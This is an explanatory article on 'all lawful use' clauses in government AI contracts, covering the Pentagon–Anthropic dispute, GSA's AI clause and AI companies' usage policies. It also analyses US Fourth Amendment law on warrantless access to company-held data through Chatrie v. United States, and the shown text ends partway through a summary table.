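# "All lawful use" terms in AI contracts: does legality set a meaningful limit?

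## What is an "all lawful use" term, and why is it disputed?

An all-lawful-use term is a contract term that lets a customer use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. Contracts may word it as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". It became a public issue in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) began to demand it from its AI suppliers. Read literally, the term rules out only what is already illegal. How much that restricts a customer depends on what the law prohibits, and US law lets government agencies buy, keep and search large amounts of data about people without a warrant.

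The dispute grew out of prototype agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When the Pentagon wanted to extend the work to its classified networks, Anthropic asked for written bans on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. These were its "red lines", uses it would not permit whatever the customer wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept "all lawful purposes" instead, as OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* recounts, and Anthropic refused. In the last week of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies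 to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain federal systems and contracts on security grounds. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's refusal, AFP reported in *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026). It accepted the lawful-purposes wording and announced the same two red lines, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon then gave its contractors until 29 September to remove every Anthropic product, according to memos that Breaking Defense (2026) obtained. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). As of early December 2026, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work,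 and its rivals supply the classified networks on lawful-use terms.

### How an AI company can limit a customer

A customer who pays for an AI model usually gets a licence, which is permission to use the model within a stated scope, while the company keeps ownership. The scope can be as narrow as translating documents for one office or as broad as any lawful use. A customer who uses the model outside that scope breaks the contract, and the company can then usually end it.

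Most AI companies also publish a usage policy, a set of rules on what anyone may do with their models. These rules can forbid things the law allows. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use, though no statute required the ban. A usage policy binds a customer only if the contract incorporates it, meaning that a sentence in the contract makes the policy part of the agreement. If the parties leave that sentence out, or add one saying that the contract prevails in a conflict, the policy cannot prohibit that customer from doing what the contract allows.

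Companies also build technical limits around a model, called deployment safeguards: learned refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. These work independently of the contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how the consumer version of ChatGPT declined the publication's request to help rank targets for drone strikes. The refusal did not depend on whether the strikes would have been lawful.

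OpenAI rests much of its defence of the Pentagon deal on this distinction. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work after reducing their technical guardrails. OpenAI argues that its own red lines are safer because it keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack. It runs the models in the cloud instead of installing them on military devices, uses classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) and involves staff with security clearances. The argument has some force, since a filter can block a use that a contract would only give OpenAI grounds to complain about afterwards. But in making it, OpenAI also concedes some doubt that the contract's wording would hold, since it would otherwise have less need of the filter.

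An all-lawful-use term permits the customer to use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the usage policy would otherwise prohibit. It is much less clear how the term affects the model's safeguards, and whether it also entitles the customer to a model that will carry out every lawful request.

The Pentagon appears to have wanted OpenAI models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained contract papers, including a version of the OpenAI agreement that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was the Pentagon's draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account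 is accurate, the document shows only what the Pentagon asked for. The agreement of 27 February has a passage under the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of its text.

### What the January 2026 memo ordered

The Pentagon's demand comes from the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memo to senior military leaders that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Under a heading about "Responsible AI", he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary in charge of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any departmental contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 8 July 2026.

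The order is broad, covering office chatbots as well as systems for choosing targets. It is also loosely drafted. It demands *models* free of usage policies, but those policies bind through contracts and are not a property of models. The demand could therefore mean contracts without the company's rules, software that refuses less, or both. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" arose from this ambiguity.

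The rest of the memo helps explain why Hegseth wanted the term. He described military AI as a race in which the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend). He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. He also made it a main buying criterion that suppliers deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A supplier who has to approve uses one at a time does not fit that timetable. The procurement-law comment *Governance as a "Blocker"* notes that if the vendor no longer restricts uses, the government has to manage the risk, at a time when retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the department's contracting staff.

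No published text of a standard clause has come to light, although the Pentagon may well be using one in contracts that it does not release. Early in the year, a law-firm note on LexBlog described the language as "not yet publicly released", and nothing since has clearly changed that. The Pentagon did issue contract templates on 20 October 2026, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) does not mention lawful use. It describes the templates as carrying out a presidential order that requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and politically neutral.

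The term has spread through individual contracts. OpenAI has published an excerpt of its agreement, which grants use "for all lawful purposes" with added conditions. By the start of May, seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, had accepted "any lawful use" in classified settings, according to a Guardian story relayed by Claw Times. The public cannot check whether all seven agreed to the same wording, and small differences could matter a great deal.

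Civilian purchasing is easier to examine because the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's buying, drafted its AI clause in public. An early version gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Thompson Hine's *Government increases compliance obligations for contractors providing or using AI* points out that the draft did not define this phrase. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft also prohibited a model's guardrails from blocking lawful government tasks, but would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. It therefore seems that suppliers would not have had to remove any refusals a model learned in training. Burr & Forman read the provision as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

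The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that, where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service of the contractor. This gives contracts standard wording for overriding a usage policy. It is less clear whether the final clause kept the draft's lawful-purpose licence. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) goes through the main changes and does not mention the licence.

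### Legality as a stand-in for acceptability

A company that signs an all-lawful-use term is using legality, which is easier to check, as a proxy for acceptability. Suppose a woman lends her car to a neighbour for a month on the single condition that he drive it legally. She does not have to think of every misuse in advance, and he can drive without ringing her before each trip. The traffic code is public, and the police enforce it for her. Her condition rules out drunk driving and speeding, but it does not stop him smoking in the car or parking it every night across the road from a former girlfriend's house, at least until his behaviour meets the legal definition of stalking. If she wanted to rule out those uses as well, she needed to prohibit them explicitly.

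There is a serious case for using legality as the test of acceptable use. Elected legislatures make the law and courts interpret it, whereas nobody elected the managers of an AI company. Some people who distrust military AI also worry about companies making these decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that properly belong to the state, including what guardrails to set. A uniform legal standard also keeps commanders from discovering during an operation that two suppliers have set different limits.

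As OpenAI summarises it, Anthropic did not believe that the contracts it had seen would uphold its two red lines. This complaint is narrower than a claim to run the military, and it can be tested because it is about how well the proxy works. The car example also makes the arrangement look better than it is in one respect, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules that define its own lawful conduct, while the neighbour does not write the traffic code.

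1. Does the law forbid the harmful uses? If it already forbade everything the red lines are meant to prevent, Anthropic's bans would have cost the Pentagon nothing, and dropping them would have cost Anthropic nothing. The difficulty is the legal but harmful use: one that breaks no law in force but does the kind of harm a red line exists to stop. OpenAI says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal. Yet three days after the deal the two sides announced extra wording on personal data that the government buys commercially, which suggests that the original text had not settled the matter.

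2. Is the law clear? A contract that points to the law takes on all the law's open questions. Lawyers can disagree for years about what counts as a search or as surveillance, and an analyst at a keyboard needs an answer the same afternoon. In practice somebody's reading will govern in the meantime, and on a classified network it will most likely be the reading of the customer's own lawyers.

3. Is the law stable? Statutes change slowly, but much of what restrains the Pentagon is its own policy. The OpenAI contract cites Directive 3000.09, the department's rules on autonomous weapons, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so that a later loosening would not loosen the contract. Whether the published words achieve that is a question of drafting.

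4. Can anyone enforce it? OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that its classifiers let it check for itself. Both depend on the company finding out. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. People outside the companies have still less to go on. The Intercept had to sue for its 400 or so pages of contract documents, and in OpenAI's February amendments the government redacted the whole of the section headed "System Oversight".

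## How do usage policies and contracts differ in where they draw the line?

The usage policies of the large AI companies are stricter than the law on some uses, but seldom on all of them. A single policy may ban one use outright, a second only where it is illegal, and a third only without the consent of the people affected. How much a policy adds to the law depends mostly on these conditions.

### What the published policies forbid

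OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, has the most categorical rule on weapons. It forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". The ban is not limited to illegal activity, so it covers a licensed arms maker as well as a terrorist. On surveillance, OpenAI mostly bans specific techniques. According to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, users may not build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, identify people in public spaces by their biometrics in real time, or predict crime from personal traits alone. An agency could analyze purchased location records the day after an event without doing any of these things.

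The same policy requires OpenAI's prior review and approval for national security or intelligence work, so intelligence agencies have to negotiate their use instead of just following the published rules. Under its published principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade legal obligations or oversight, or high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". These principles are looser on weapons than the public policy, which bars people from using ChatGPT even to help buy a rifle. They apparently allow an approved agency to use OpenAI's tools in decisions about force, as long as the human judgment involved is "appropriate".

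Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reports that it adds provisions on weapons development and states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry, provided the use complies. Anthropic's rules on surveillance are older and mix several kinds of wording. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* described the company's position on law enforcement as restricting "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring" while supporting "appropriate back-office and analytical use". Much police intelligence work could fit either description. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page, bars customers from using AI agents to track people's movements or online activities "without notification or consent". A privacy rule that ConductAtlas captured in March 2026 forbids violating privacy rights "as defined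 by applicable privacy laws", which adds nothing to a government customer's promise to obey the law.

Some of this wording constrained agencies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance. Agencies would have had little reason to complain about a rule that only repeated the law. Anthropic has also made exceptions. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons.

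The other four companies differ widely. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbade using personal data or biometrics without *legally required* consent, but it also forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, whether or not a law required it. Google reserved the right to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. In February 2025, it revised its separate AI principles, removing a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. The new principles refer more generally to international law and human rights.

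In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibited persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. It also barred US police departments from using the Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, which is lawful in most of the country. Meta's policy for its Llama models banned all military and espionage uses until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. xAI came closest to a legality test. Its January 2025 policy required users to obey the law and not to harm people, with few specific bans beyond extreme cases such as weapons of mass destruction.

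### One request under seven kinds of wording

Suppose a federal agency wants to know who attended a protest in a city square. It buys location records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, often from phone apps. It picks out the 8,000 phones that were in the square that afternoon and traces each one home to find the owner's name and address. Then it asks an AI model to write a profile of each owner, covering their employer, friends, public posts and other protests they attended. Suppose also that no current law forbids any of these steps.

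| Kind of wording | Example | Does the request pass? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare legality test | Use "for any lawful purpose" | Yes | Whether a statute or court ruling forbids a step |
| Ban qualified by "illegal" or "unauthorised" | No violation of privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws" | Yes | The same legal question |
| Ban qualified by consent | No tracking "without notification or consent" | Disputed | Whether accepting a phone app's terms counts |
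| Named prohibition | No "mass domestic surveillance" | Probably not | What "mass" and "surveillance" mean |
| Outside norm | Use must respect international human rights | Probably not | Who interprets the norm |
| Company approval | National security use only after the company's review | Either way | What the company decides |
| Licence limited to a task | Translating documents for one office | No | What the contract lists as the work |

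The first two rows give the same result despite their different wording. A term that begins "you may not" and ends "unlawfully" is still a legality test, because it bans only what the law already bans. Readers can easily miss this because such terms tend to appear in long lists alongside bans on lawful uses. "Unauthorised" is slightly less predictable, since it leaves open whose authorisation counts. If a senior official in the agency can authorise the profiling, the customer can satisfy the rule by approving its own use.

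Consent seems stronger, since nobody at the protest agreed to let the government profile them. But the agency's lawyers would reply that each phone's owner accepted an app's privacy terms, which mentioned sharing location data with partners. The wording on Anthropic's help page helps their argument, because a customer could read "without notification or consent" as forbidding only tracking that lacks both. A notice buried in a weather app might then be enough. To exclude the protest request, a drafter would have to require consent to this specific use by this agency.

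In ordinary English, "mass domestic surveillance" describes the request fairly well, so a company that bans it has grounds to object. A government lawyer could credibly reply that 8,000 people at a single event are a defined group rather than a mass, and that studying records the agency already owns is not surveillance because it has watched nobody. A company that leaves the terms undefined has to win that argument with its own customer. Under a bare legality test, the company has no argument to make, however plainly the request does the harm that the red line was meant to prevent.

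Human rights norms probably apply to the request more directly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States has ratified, protects peaceful assembly and forbids "arbitrary" as well as unlawful interference with privacy, so a government can breach it while obeying its domestic statutes. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty wrote that technology for identifying individual participants in a crowd may infringe their privacy. These norms are hard to apply, however, because a supplier and a US agency that disagreed about the treaty would have no obvious forum for settling the dispute, and a contracting officer is unlikely to accept a UN committee's reading as binding.

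A licence limited to a task is the most dependable of these limits for the protest request, and it does not require anybody to define surveillance. If the drafter overlooks a harmful use, a narrow licence still excludes it, whereas a named prohibition would leave the customer free to go ahead. The drawback is that a narrow licence also excludes harmless uses, and someone has to amend the contract to allow each one. An agency that wants a general-purpose assistant for 50,000 staff can reasonably object to that. The breadth of the task also matters, since a licence for "threat analysis at public events" might allow the whole protest request.

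### How GSA wrote a lawful-use term and took it out

The General Services Administration's clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001, changed in just over three months from an all-lawful-use term to something closer to a task-limited licence.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the draft published on 6 March, included a licence for any lawful government purpose and said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A separate paragraph gave the clause precedence over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or the model's maker. Together these provisions left a usage policy with very little effect on lawful government use, because the precedence rule overrode any contrary policy and the rule on refusals covered any filter the company had built to enforce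 it.

Because the draft did not require retraining, the supplier could have left the model's learned refusal of the protest request in place, but it would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the request to enforce company policy. The agency's employee would see much the same refusal in both cases, so anyone applying the rule would have had to find out from the company which mechanism had produced it.

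The licence would also have extended beyond federal civilian agencies. GSA defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through it under two sections of federal law, one of which opens its technology contracts to state and local governments. A city police department could apparently have claimed the same right to any lawful use. But the draft let the parties revise the licence paragraph by agreement in an individual order, so the term was only a default. A large AI company could have tried to negotiate a ban on surveillance. A small contractor reselling someone else's model would have been in a worse position. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* considers a contractor whose relationship with the model's maker rests on a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. The draft made the contractor responsible for the maker's compliance, so the contractor could have promised the government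 every lawful use of a model that it could itself use only under the maker's policy.

Contractors objected quickly. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from its planned contract update (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). On 17 June it published a second draft, which removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the rule against refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to carry them out. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but wanted other parts of the clause changed.

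The June draft kept the rule that the clause overrides the supplier's terms, but it narrowed the licence, so the rule overrides less. Under the March draft, the clause granted every lawful purpose, so a policy against profiling protesters automatically conflicted with it. Under the June draft, the policy conflicts with the clause only if the work the agency ordered includes such profiling. An agency that bought a model to summarise grant applications could not use the precedence rule to override the policy, because the clause never gave it the right to profile anyone. The effect of a precedence rule therefore depends on what the rest of the contract grants.

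An agency might also have challenged refusals under another term in the June draft, which required contractors to *ensure* that their models met "Unbiased AI Principles". The March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that the stricter requirement had practical consequences for suppliers whose models have built-in safety or content policies. They advised contractors to record when a model declined a government-relevant query, in case questions about compliance arose later.

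GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause probably keeps the June licence, because Will, who reviewed GSA's changes since June, reports no return of the lawful-purpose grant or the ban on refusals. The clause also keeps the precedence rule, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists click-wrap agreements (which a user accepts by clicking a button) among the documents the clause overrides.

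The final clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that reduces guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases biased output, or makes the model less accurate. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may already have been using the altered model for some time. A separate provision requires only "reasonable efforts" to provide at least 30 days' access to a new major version before the old one is withdrawn. The notice goes to the customer, and an agency that wants fewer refusals may welcome a weaker guardrail. Nothing in the rule as Zava and Will describe it gives the public a way to learn of the change.

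The government kept plenty of leverage without a lawful-use term. It may run its own tests on the deployed model, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that it may now suspend use at any time. The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Will also reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text was a clear improvement, but saw some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". An agency annoyed by a model's refusals can test for them, suspend the model and buy another. This is ordinary customer pressure, and a supplier that cares about its policy can keep it and lose the sale.

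The history of the clause weakens the claim that the government needs an all-lawful-use term to buy AI. In January the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts include one, but by June GSA had concluded that it could buy AI for much of the rest of the government without it. Most civilian buyers want help with documents, which a contracting officer can describe in advance, while a military headquarters may not know months ahead what it will need from a model. That difference supports a broad licence for military operations, but the January order also covers the Pentagon's office software.

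### Two suppliers' terms with Israel

Microsoft has shown that a company can enforce a named prohibition against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft commissioned an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that Israel's defence ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had disabled a set of services for a unit of the ministry, and that its rule is not to provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

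Smith's explanation did not depend on whether the recording broke Israeli law, because Microsoft's terms gave the company a separate basis for its decision. Under an all-lawful-use term, the legal question would have come first, and the customer's government would have answered it confidently.

The case is less encouraging about detection. Microsoft did not look at the customer's content, which its privacy commitments protect, and relied on its own business records and communications. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists with inside sources prompted the later inquiry that led to the cut-off. Microsoft also could not stop the surveillance by withdrawing its services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August story,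 and that the newspaper's sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud.

Amazon and Google supply Israel with cloud services under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the two companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access to their services, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders or campaigners to press the companies to withdraw. If the account is right, Amazon and Google have no contractual power to enforce their published usage policies against Israel, and the law is the main limit left.

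A contract that crosses borders cannot use "lawful" as a limit without specifying a jurisdiction, and a government customer will usually prefer its own, where it writes the laws. The outlets also described a signalling arrangement for cases in which a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. The company would pay the Israeli government an amount matching the foreign country's telephone code, so that Israel would know which country had made the demand. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations.

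## When does the US government need a warrant for data a company holds?

If a contract allows every lawful use, the limits on what the government may do with personal data have to come from the law. The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". The police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge or magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must specify what the police may search.

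These requirements apply only to searches. If an agency gets a person's records in a way that is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant or even suspicion, although Congress can impose its own rules. Much of the litigation over company-held data is therefore about what counts as a search.

### The search test and the third-party doctrine

Courts used to decide whether a search had occurred by asking whether officers had physically intruded on private property. The Supreme Court moved away from that test in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Government agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. They never entered the booth, but the Court held that they had conducted a search because the caller had justifiably relied on his conversation being private.

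Justice Harry Blackmun restated the resulting test in the Supreme Court case *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Blackmun saw that the first part could fail if the government announced on television that it would start entering homes without warrants, because people might then stop expecting privacy at home. In such a case, he wrote, courts would have to ask what people *should* be able to expect.

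Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The doctrine comes largely from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents were investigating Mitch Miller over an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia. They served his two banks with subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents and do not require probable cause. The banks gave the agents copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him.

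Justice Lewis Powell, writing for seven justices, held that this was not a search of anything belonging to Miller. The documents were the banks' own business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed. He also could not reasonably expect their contents to stay private, since he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information to the government. This was true even if the customer had trusted the bank to use the information only for a limited purpose, and even though a federal statute required the banks to keep the records.

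*Smith* extended this reasoning to telephones. A woman in Baltimore began receiving threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant or court order, asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from his home. The company used a device called a pen register, which logged a call to the woman.

Blackmun doubted that callers expected these numbers to be secret, since the phone company needs them to connect a call and prints the long-distance ones on the bill. Even if Smith expected secrecy, Blackmun reasoned, the expectation was unreasonable because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. Blackmun also stressed how little the device collected, since it picked up no sound and could not show whether the call had gone through. *Smith* therefore covers metadata (data about a communication, such as who contacted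 whom), while *Katz* still protects the conversation itself. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend its bulk collection of phone records.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Smith*, argued that people accept a risk only if they have a choice, and that few could realistically give up the telephone. He also objected to treating a disclosure to one company as a disclosure to everyone: "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all." A list of calls could expose a journalist's sources or the contacts of an unpopular political group, even if nobody on the list had broken the law.

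Congress had already limited the effect of *Miller*. According to EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, the 1978 law of that name generally requires federal agencies to give customers notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses their records. An agency that skips these steps can break the law even if it satisfies the Fourth Amendment. A contract that permits only lawful uses requires compliance with statutes like this one as well as the Constitution, so statutes can protect some of the data that the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected.

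### Why the Court made an exception for phone location

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States* (reproduced on FindLaw). In an armed robbery investigation, prosecutors had obtained court orders for the phone records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter. The statute they used required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to the investigation. The phone companies produced 12,898 location points covering 127 days, based on the cell sites (radio antennas) his phone had connected to.

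Under a straightforward reading of *Miller* and *Smith*, these were business records that Carpenter had shared with his phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, declined to apply the doctrine. He thought location records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers. A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the companies kept the records for up to five years. The police could therefore look back at the movements of nearly anyone, including people they had never previously suspected.

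Roberts also rejected the idea that people voluntarily share this information, because carrying a phone is practically necessary and the phone creates location records without its owner doing anything except switching it on. Marshall had made a similar objection in 1979, but Roberts applied his reasoning only to location and did not overrule *Smith*.

He described the ruling as narrow. It held that getting seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period would be. It did not disturb *Miller* or *Smith*, or question conventional tools such as security cameras. It also did not consider "collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security", a large omission for anyone trying to work out what the Pentagon may lawfully do.

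Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, thought the distinction made no sense. The government would need a warrant for a week of rough location data, he wrote, but not for a record of every credit card purchase and phone call a person made over months or years.

### *Chatrie* and two hours of location data

The Supreme Court returned to the question about shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police could not identify him, but he appeared to have been talking on a mobile phone beforehand, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. This one covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

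Google answered the warrant from Location History, a feature that logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each user's movements, including those outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

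The trial court thought the warrant was unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel held that there had been no search at all. When the full Fourth Circuit reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and four other justices, found the case for protection at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. It recorded an average of 720 positions a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter. Users also consulted and edited it as a personal journal of where they had been, which made it similar to the emails and photographs they kept on Google's servers.

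The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of someone's movements reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, for example to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. She added that a geofence also lets officers pick a place first, such as a gun show or a political rally, and find out who was there.

Her more general answer was that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information for something to count as a search. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the agents had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit means even less when the police can use hindsight to choose their two hours from a database that covers every hour. Kagan also pointed out that any grace period would be hard to administer. If the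 limit were six hours, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

A 1983 precedent, *Knotts*, favored the government. In that case, officers used a radio beeper to follow a car. Kagan distinguished it partly because the beeper was crude and partly because the car had stayed on public roads, whereas people carry phones indoors. The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this answer defeated the government's argument, because whether something is a search cannot depend on what the police find.

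On the third-party doctrine, the government argued that Location History was optional, since users had to switch it on and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature, and did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location. Her broader argument applies to almost any app. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, involves opting in to some service that stores their data, and in her view people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

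Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote for a different reason. He would abandon the *Katz* test and ask whether the government had searched Chatrie's property. He thought it had, because Google's terms called the data "your" information and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it.

### What the dissenters objected to, and what went back

Justice Samuel Alito, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, objected in dissent to both the decision to hear the case and the result. Google had changed its system in July 2025 to keep Location History on users' devices, and said it could no longer answer such warrants. The ruling was also unlikely to help Chatrie, because the police had relied on a magistrate's warrant. Alito therefore considered the ruling an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure.

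On the merits, Alito thought *Miller* settled the matter. Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service, and Google had told users in its terms that it might use the data for advertising and share it with law enforcement. The request covered two hours and centred on a public place. Barrett, who had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

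In his best argument, Alito asked why location should get protection when bank records do not. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as phones, and bank records can show which clinics a person visits and which political and religious groups they support. He asked the same about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Gorsuch, who wanted more protection, also asked why location was not "truly shared" if bank records were. Kagan's opinion gives good reasons for protecting location, but it does much less to explain why *Miller* should remain good law.

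The obsolescence objection is weaker. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect location data, including Starbucks's. Starbucks's privacy notice covers "precise" location and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep the data. A police request for that data would now seem to be a search too.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the search was reasonable. That court has to consider whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each of its three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because the warrant let officers choose whom to investigate further without returning to a magistrate. She noted that the officers first sought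 more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether good faith makes the evidence admissible, and NC Criminal Law expects that it will.

### Which kinds of data have protection now

The table shows the constitutional position when an agency demands data from a company. Statutes may add further protection.

| Type of data | Fourth Amendment protection | Reason |
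|---|---|---|
| Bank records | Clearly not | *Miller* is still good law |
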